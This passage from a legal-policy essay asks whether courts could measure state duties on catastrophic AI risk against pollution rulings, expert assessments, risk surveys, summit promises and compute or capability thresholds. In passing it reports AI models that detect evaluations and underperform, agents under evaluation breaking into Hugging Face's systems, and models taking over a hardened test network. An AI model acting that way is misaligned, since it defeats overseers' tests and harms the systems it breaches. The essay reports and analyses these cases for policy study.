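*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) involved more scientific doubt. A father and son lived near a plant in Baia Mare that used cyanide to extract gold. In January 2000 a dam there broke and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water. The son had asthma, and the court found no proof that the plant had made it worse. It still held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life. An official environmental study had identified the dangers in 1993, but the state had neither assessed them adequately nor informed the residents. The court cited the precautionary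 principle in its reasoning.

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights extended this reasoning to the right to life. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste around Naples and Caserta, in the Campania region. The area, known as the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), has about 2.9 million people in 90 municipalities. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 1996 that the authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988, and that cancer deaths had risen in parts of the region.

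Italy argued that nobody had proved that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, though it did not seriously dispute that such waste can kill. The judges did not require that proof. They found a risk to life that was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable", and treated it as imminent because the applicants had lived for years in places the state had listed as polluted.

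The court reasoned that uncertainty did not release Italy from its duty because one of a state's main tasks is to find out how large a risk is. If uncertainty cancelled the duty, a state could escape it by failing to investigate. Italy had no systematic programme for mapping the contamination until 2013. Two years earlier, the US Navy had acted on the limited information available and told its personnel in the area to take precautions.

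The judges told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform within two years of the judgment becoming final. They left Italy wide latitude over specific measures and set no maximum level of dioxin or target for cancer rates.

Some applicants in the case lost because they could not show that they or their relatives had lived in an affected municipality. The associations also lost, because the judges confined the more generous rule from *KlimaSeniorinnen* to climate change. The doubt in this case was about how a known poison affected particular people, so a government that denies a danger exists, as Germany did with the collider, is in a stronger position.

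### Foreseeable threats under the UN covenant

In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It said they must also give due regard to precaution when protecting the environment. General comments do not bind states as judgments do, but the covenant has more than 170 parties, and courts often consult the committee's reading of it.

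"Reasonably foreseeable" is a looser test than "imminent" and sets no minimum probability. In 2019 the committee applied it against Paraguay, where a farm worker had died after heavy pesticide spraying near his home and the authorities had failed to enforce their own rules. But a foreseeable threat can still be too distant. In the Torres Strait Islanders' case against Australia, most members found no violation of the right to life, partly because the islands might become uninhabitable only in 10 to 15 years, which left time for protective measures.

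### Why some claimants won without a probability

| Case | Official warning | Source of the danger | Mechanism | People within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar (1978) | None; the reactor was not yet running | One reactor | Undisputed | A farmer within a mile | Court upheld the law |
| Swiss reactors (1997, 2000) | None that the court accepted | One plant in each case | Alleged defects | Neighbours | No right to a hearing |
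| Collider (2008–2010) | None; official reviews found no danger | One machine | Most physicists rejected it | Everyone | Claims failed |
| Kentucky railway (1946) | None; experts disagreed | One mine | Landslide | People on passing trains | Railway won on appeal |
| *Öneryıldız* (2004) | Expert report | One rubbish tip | Methane explosion | Families beside the tip | Violation |
| *Tătar* (2009) | Environmental study | One gold plant | Cyanide pollution | Neighbours | Violation |
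| *Cannavacciuolo* (2025) | Parliamentary inquiries | Many illegal dumps | Toxic exposure | Residents of listed municipalities | Violation |

An official warning seems to have helped claimants most, because the court could rely on what the state already knew instead of choosing between experts. The successful claimants could also all name a source and a mechanism of harm that the court took seriously, and show that particular people were exposed to the danger. The Kalkar farmer had most of this and still lost, but Germany had a licensing law that demanded strict precautions, whereas Turkey, Romania and Italy had largely failed to act on what they knew.

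The three European victories need careful interpretation because the judges ruled after the tip had exploded, the dam had broken and the waste was already in the ground. Hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time. The Kentucky railway is the only claimant in the table to win a case about a disaster that had not begun. But it was suing a private company, and everyone understood the danger a landslide posed to trains.

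Even so, the cases are fairly strong evidence that a court can find a danger real without a figure for its probability. The phrase "degree of probability" appears in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v Switzerland*, but the judges never said what degree would have been enough. In the collider case, a figure would not have helped the claimant, because she could not explain where the danger came from.

The cases are much less useful to a judge who has to decide how much protection is enough. In Istanbul the remedy was obvious, because engineers knew how to vent methane. In Italy the court could order the state to investigate, monitor and inform without deciding what level of contamination was acceptable. At Kalkar the question was how much risk from a properly licensed technology the public should have to bear, and the judges found no legal criteria for answering it.

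## What do scientific assessments of catastrophic AI risk agree on?

Claimants in the European pollution cases won largely because an official study had already warned the state. Governments have set up two international groups of experts to assess AI, and both have warned of possible catastrophe. Neither has given a probability, and, unlike with the IPCC's summaries, governments did not approve the text of either group's reports.

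### Two assessments that governments requested but did not approve

The older assessment came out of an AI safety summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second and latest full edition and uses evidence published before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provides much of the secretariat.

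The drafting has some of the IPCC's features. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, AI companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. But the writers decide the final text. The nominees "provided technical feedback only", and a disclaimer states that the text may not represent the views of any government that supported the work. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not among the 29 countries.

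The team also published two short updates in late 2025. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio explained that the field moves too quickly for just one publication a year.

The newer group is a United Nations panel. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, and its 40 members serve until February 2029 and must report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

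The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report in July. The panel's members, two of them American, serve in a personal capacity. They describe the report as a "broad consensus" and say that no member has to endorse every point. They also say that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or states' own biological programmes. A claimant worried about those dangers would need other evidence.

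Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but that governments act on assessments that take account of political realities. Both AI groups have chosen independence. That probably makes their findings more candid than a negotiated summary would be, but it also makes them easier for a government to disown in court.

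A judge should also be careful about treating the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the earlier project, and the panel repeatedly cites that project's report.

### Agreement that nobody can guarantee safety

Both groups find that AI capabilities are improving quickly and that nobody has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control. They report that some models can detect when researchers are testing them, so tests before release might miss a dangerous ability. They also agree that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late.

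These findings mostly concern the lack of assurance that AI is safe. Bengio said of the UN panel's report that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). An expert can accept that statement and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

Experts disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues report that opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Some researchers consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The UN panel says the actual extent of the risk from biological weapons remains "poorly understood". Neither AI group has applied anything like the IPCC's fixed probability terms to catastrophe.

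Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero". This helps a claimant little, since physicists could not put the risk from the Large Hadron Collider at exactly zero either. The AI assessments do give an account of how the harm could come about, which the woman who sued over the collider lacked. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has the ability to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

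They also wrote that current systems lacked the abilities to bring about such a scenario. That statement became less reassuring in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in its first thematic brief, which it announced that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

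These documents do not all define *loss of control* the same way. The UN brief uses the term when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Somebody stopped the agents in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach falls outside this stricter definition, though it arguably comes close to meeting the UN brief's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a definition near the stricter one. It treats test results so far as early evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control.

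### What happens when researchers are asked for a number

The official assessments don't give a probability of catastrophe, but several groups have tried to estimate one. Grace and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15 percent of those they contacted.

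Respondents received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Cause and period in the question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

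The second row should not exceed the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, which may account for part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate to report. Wording had an even larger effect on timing. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, but when they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116.

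The median and the average differ because many respondents gave very low figures and a minority gave very high ones. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Respondents disagree so much that "AI researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction" is a poor summary of their views.

Legal writing can make such surveys even less clear. Druzin and colleagues cite two from 2022. In one, about a third of researchers in language technology agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. In the other, about half of a different group put the odds of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or higher. The article combines the two results, so the third who found a catastrophe plausible also appear to have put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or higher, an error that opposing counsel would quickly find.

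The survey shows that concern is common among people who build the technology, which would help a claimant whose opponent called the danger a fringe belief. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at forecasting wars, epidemics or how governments will react.

### Forecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to address that weakness by including skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other fields. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, at first within their own group and later in mixed groups.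 They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The specialists' estimates are about six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Estimates for the broader catastrophe are four to six times as high as those for extinction, so the choice of definition matters nearly as much as the choice of expert. The groups debated for months, but the gap between their estimates hardly narrowed.

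The superforecasters' record on AI is bad, which weakens the case for a court to trust them on their record. They gave an AI system a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups' estimates were far too low, though the specialists did somewhat better. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on extinction, so the record does not show who is right about 2100.

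People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become specialists in its risks or to join such a tournament, which could skew the specialists' forecasts. About 42 percent of all the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

The institute then ran a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's reasons. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Their estimates were much closer, at about 40 and 30 percent, when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes. Much of the dispute therefore concerns how soon,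 and how abruptly, AI might become that dangerous. The most informative test they identified was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By their own estimates, even that result would narrow the gap only slightly.

Newer panels have mostly asked questions that can be answered sooner. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys several hundred experts on topics such as AI progress, energy use and work. Bengio and colleagues used the institute's capability forecasts, along with OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration by 2030. The UN panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers and superforecasters forecast economic growth. Participants differed widely about growth even when they assumed the same AI progress, and this accounted for most of their disagreement.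 Disagreement about AI's effect on human survival would probably be at least as great.

### Models of an epidemic and a cyberattack

Researchers can assess one route to harm more easily than the risk that AI will end humanity. They can split the route into steps and estimate each one.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With tighter control of AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the second estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

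Over ten years, those annual figures amount to chances of about 3, 14 and 4 percent. These estimates are close to what a court would want, because they compare the danger with and without a particular set of precautions. If judges accepted the estimates, they could see how much extra risk a government was taking by not requiring DNA screening.

The experts mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests showed that it already had in spring 2025. Taken literally, their answers then implied that the annual risk had risen fivefold. But the early result may also mean that the test was a poorer guide to real danger than they had assumed.

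Laboratory trials with people have had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier trials found little or no effect. In a later randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks for eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group (four people) and 7 percent of the internet group (five people) completed the core sequence, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is too small to rule out a meaningful effect, and the models it tested are now a year and a half old. Still, it is a good reason not to treat an AI's high test score as a measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory.

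*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated these quantities from AI systems' scores on two hacking tests. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of outcomes.

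The method makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the rest, but it cannot make the inputs more certain. If an analyst knows each of the four quantities only to within a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine each way. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 81. These models also cover ordinary criminal and state-backed attacks, for which there is a good deal of data. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would need several more steps that nobody has observed.

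### Why the estimates stay apart

The most obvious reason is that there are no past cases to count. Engineers who disagree about how likely an old dam is to fail can look at how often similar dams have failed. No AI system has caused mass death, so nobody can check whether a forecaster who says 1 percent is more accurate than one who says 10 percent.

Climate scientists have no past example of this century's warming either, but they agree on the mechanism and can test its parts against measurements. AI researchers disagree about the mechanism itself, both whether training tends to produce systems with dangerous goals of their own and whether such a system could overcome human resistance. Because of these disagreements, two people can accept every experimental result so far and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

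The estimates also vary partly because they define "catastrophe" differently, as the tournament's figures illustrate. The term may mean 100,000 deaths from an epidemic, the death of a tenth of humanity, or a future in which people survive but no longer make the important decisions. Some estimates cover the period to 2100, while others have no end date.

A less familiar difficulty, and perhaps the most important one for a court, is that most of these estimates already include a guess about what governments will do. Suppose one forecaster thinks unregulated AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe but expects regulation to cut that risk by nine-tenths. Another thinks the risk is 2 percent and that regulation will make no difference. Both will give an estimate of 2 percent. A judge deciding whether a state must regulate needs the estimate of risk without regulation, which for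 the first forecaster is 20 percent. If the judge used the 2 percent figure and found the danger too small to require action, the judge would be declining to require regulation because the forecaster had assumed it would happen.

The IPCC avoids this by separating the two questions. It estimates how much warming follows from a given amount of CO2, and uses scenarios to describe future emissions. The biosecurity study separated the questions in a similar way for one route, so its three figures are more useful than a single probability of doom, even though they rest on expert judgement.

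### From a test result to a probability of harm

The evidence is much better on what AI systems can do, which researchers can measure. The UN panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. On a test in which an AI must reproduce known security flaws in 1,507 real cases, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model did better than 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

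The UK AI Security Institute reported an example on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It tested the two OpenAI models on its most difficult simulated company network, which its staff had hardened without planting a way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. The median cost of a run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network.

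This is solid evidence, and others could repeat the test, but it applies to particular conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Estimating the yearly chance of a disaster from this result would require several more quantities. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
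|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year by people using such a model | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed against a defended network | 5% | 50% |
| Share of successes that lead to mass deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected disasters | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 2 years |

The guesses differ by factors of 100, 10 and 10, and the results by a factor of 10,000. The institute's test is mainly relevant to the second row, and only partly, because live defenders might notice the intrusion. It provides little evidence about the first row, which depends on who can get a model without safeguards and what they want. The third depends on hospitals, power grids and water systems. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so more capable models could raise or lower the figure in the second row.

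Bengio and colleagues write that the main evidence gap for biological and chemical weapons is how to translate the abilities AI models have demonstrated into estimates of risk. They add that existing tests may overstate or understate the risk. A test might overstate it by leaving out practical obstacles, or understate it because the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

Capability tests can still be useful to a judge. For example, the institute's result would refute a government's claim that AI could not break into a hardened network without expert help. But it would not show how much regulation was enough.

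### The climate chain, link by link

A court that wanted to treat AI as the Dutch judges treated emissions would need AI equivalents of a danger threshold, a measured quantity that drives the harm, a way to divide the effort among states, and governments' approval of the science.

| Link | Climate | AI | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed danger line | 1.5°C, which governments adopted | Thresholds in company policies and some laws, with no common figure | Partial |
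| Measured quantity that drives harm | Tonnes of CO2, at about 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes | Capability scores and computing power, with no agreed conversion into harm | Partial |
| Division among states | Several competing rules for sharing one total | No total to share | None |
| Approval by governments | Line-by-line approval of IPCC summaries | Governments request the assessments and nominate experts, but do not approve the text | Partial |

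The UN panel notes that leading AI developers restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but define those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. Bengio and colleagues point out that capabilities may interact in ways nobody understands well, so even with a common threshold, it could be hard to tell when a model had crossed it.

CO2 is unusually convenient to measure because a tonne from any country in any year causes nearly the same warming. Computing power looks like the best equivalent for AI, since it is countable and large training runs need a great deal of it. But Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The same amount of computing can therefore produce a much more capable system than it did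 two years earlier, and the rate of improvement depends on unpublished company research.

Capability scores measure something closer to the danger, but they cannot be added together across models. Ten models that can each break into a network are not ten times as dangerous as one, and may be hardly more dangerous if the same people use them. The closest parallel to accumulation is the release of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, so each release permanently adds to what attackers can use.

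**Division among states.** Every country emits CO2, so every country can be asked for a share of the cut. AI development is far more concentrated. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A Dutch judge could order the Netherlands to emit less because Dutch emissions add to warming, but the country has no comparable share of catastrophic AI risk. A small state might contribute through rules for companies that sell there, checks on DNA orders or preparation for attacks, but nobody has proposed a common unit for comparing those measures with restraint on AI training in California.

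This link matters less if the defendant is one of the few states where companies train the most powerful models. A claimant there could argue about what the government allows on its own territory without first working out its share of a global total.

Governments have not formally approved these assessments, but their involvement still helps claimants. A state that asked for an assessment and nominated an expert to comment on it cannot easily claim that it was unaware of the warning. Ministers have sometimes gone further. In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". His statement helps to prove what India's government knew, but it does not commit India to any level of safety. By contrast, the decisions at Bali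 and Cancún arguably committed developed countries to a range of emission cuts.

Governments could close part of this gap without waiting for better science by endorsing particular findings after experts publish them. They could do so at the second UN dialogue on AI governance, in New York in May 2027. The next annual report will inform that meeting, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

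## What have governments promised on AI, and what could a court measure it against?

Since 2023, governments have made several promises about AI in their own name, though they have not approved the text of either international AI assessment. The promises range from a general resolve to cooperate to a treaty that has not yet come into force. None of them sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

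### From Bletchley to the Council of Europe

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, accepted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that the most capable AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), is much vaguer about what they would do. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and to build policies that may differ with national circumstances. A government that studied the evidence and decided that no action was appropriate could say it had kept this promise.

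In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that called on states to stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The resolution does not cover military AI or define "undue".

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most specific of the summit texts. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of advanced AI in their jurisdictions. They also wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify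 thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

The British hosts described this more firmly. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

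The closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 set no thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later set none either.

The only treaty among these texts comes from the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights. Its AI convention requires each party to take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on any use it considers incompatible with those values. Because of the word "considers", each state decides which uses are incompatible, but a court could at least check whether the state had made the assessment.

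The convention has two weaknesses for a claimant worried about catastrophe. It is very general and, as Druzin and colleagues complain, does not specifically address existential risk. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. That exception might matter, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were being evaluated at the time.

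The convention is also not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

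| Text, from least to most definite | What governments said they would do | What a court could check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act" | Whether the state has any policy on them | Not binding |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Stop using AI that poses "undue risks" to human rights | Little, without a definition of "undue" | Recommendation |
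| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Help identify severe-risk thresholds, with proposals before the Paris summit | Whether the state worked on any proposals | Not binding |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Manage AI risks and assess the need for bans | Whether the measures exist and the assessment took place | Binding on parties once in force |

Companies made much more specific promises than governments did. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In their own declaration at the summit, government leaders only "note" these commitments. A claimant therefore cannot treat them as a promise by the state to enforce them.

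### Holding a state to its own words

A good standard is definite enough for a court to apply, is set by someone other than the party being judged, and has a known connection to harm. The 25 percent emissions cut in *Urgenda* met all three criteria reasonably well, but each of the possible standards for AI does badly on at least one.

The simplest measure is the state's own promise. A judge could write about the Seoul summit: *The minister planned in May 2024 to help prepare proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and the government must now show what became of that work.* This demand is definite because the government either has records of such work or doesn't. It is also linked to harm, since the ministers named the dangers they had in mind.

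But the ministers announced a plan and an ambition, and a government can abandon both without breaking a promise. English courts, for example, will sometimes hold a public body to a promise, but only if it was clear and unqualified. The British press release comes closer to meeting that standard than the statement does, although it dates from a government that lost office six weeks later. A state could also keep a promise to submit a proposal by proposing a very weak threshold. The French and English climate rulings held governments to targets in legislation, and no AI summit has produced such targets.

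The promises are better evidence of what governments knew. A state that signed the Bletchley Declaration would find it awkward to argue that catastrophic harm from AI was unforeseeable, because the declaration recognises the potential for such harm.

### Comparison with other states

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models. A court elsewhere could write: *Other legislatures require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, and the government has given no reason for requiring less.*

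This puts the burden of explanation on the state, much as the Dutch courts did when the Netherlands fell behind the range for developed countries. The comparison doesn't depend on the government concerned, and it is fairly definite because a judge can read the other laws.

This comparison is weak because there are few comparable states, and they have copied one another. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's law inspired the ones in New York and Illinois, so the three laws are closer to one opinion than to three independent ones. A state with no large AI developer could also reply that it has nobody to regulate in this way. And if every government does too little, comparing them will show only that each is doing about as well as the rest.

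### Counting the computation that goes into training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

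A training-compute threshold is the most definite of the candidate standards. A judge could order the regulator to obtain a risk assessment for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and everyone would understand the order, though only the developer would know which models it covered.

The amount of computation used to train a model has become a much weaker guide to its danger. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). A court order using California's threshold would miss some of the most capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend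 on monitoring computation. A commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

Kaplan's disclosure does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because the law covers any developer with at least one model above its computing threshold. But a developer must publish a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help for a time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

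Lawmakers knew that this might happen and required a state agency to report every year, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds still make sense (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The figure was meant to determine which developers have to file reports, and it still does that tolerably well, but it was never an estimate of how much computation is safe.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using a measure more closely tied to a model's ability, called *pretraining loss*. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure means a better model. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not go past a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their systems.

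Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a court could not compare their figures. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create its own safety problems. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI, with outside evaluators observing.

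### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer should add safeguards or halt. It is a more direct measure of danger than the amount of computation, but the developer usually chooses the level, runs the tests and announces the result.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the difficulty. One way to reach it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would at the baseline rate. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a safety document concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it stated in an amended share prospectus that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can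 be true, because the safety document's statement is about a single model and the prospectus's is about the company's overall rate of progress.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had meanwhile examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. It calculated from the company's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The difference between that and 2 is about eleven days of ordinary progress per year, surely less than anyone can measure. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public cannot check the November decision, because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

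From this material, a judge could make the damaging finding that a developer has told investors it has reached a threshold in its own safety policy, and that the government has not asked what safeguards followed. Anthropic's policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A claimant could argue that only governments can solve this kind of problem.

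A developer's threshold has a serious defect as a minimum for the state, though. If courts enforced the thresholds companies published, cautious companies would face the most litigation, and every company would have a reason to promise less. Mayer made the same objection to turning governments' climate policies into binding minimums.

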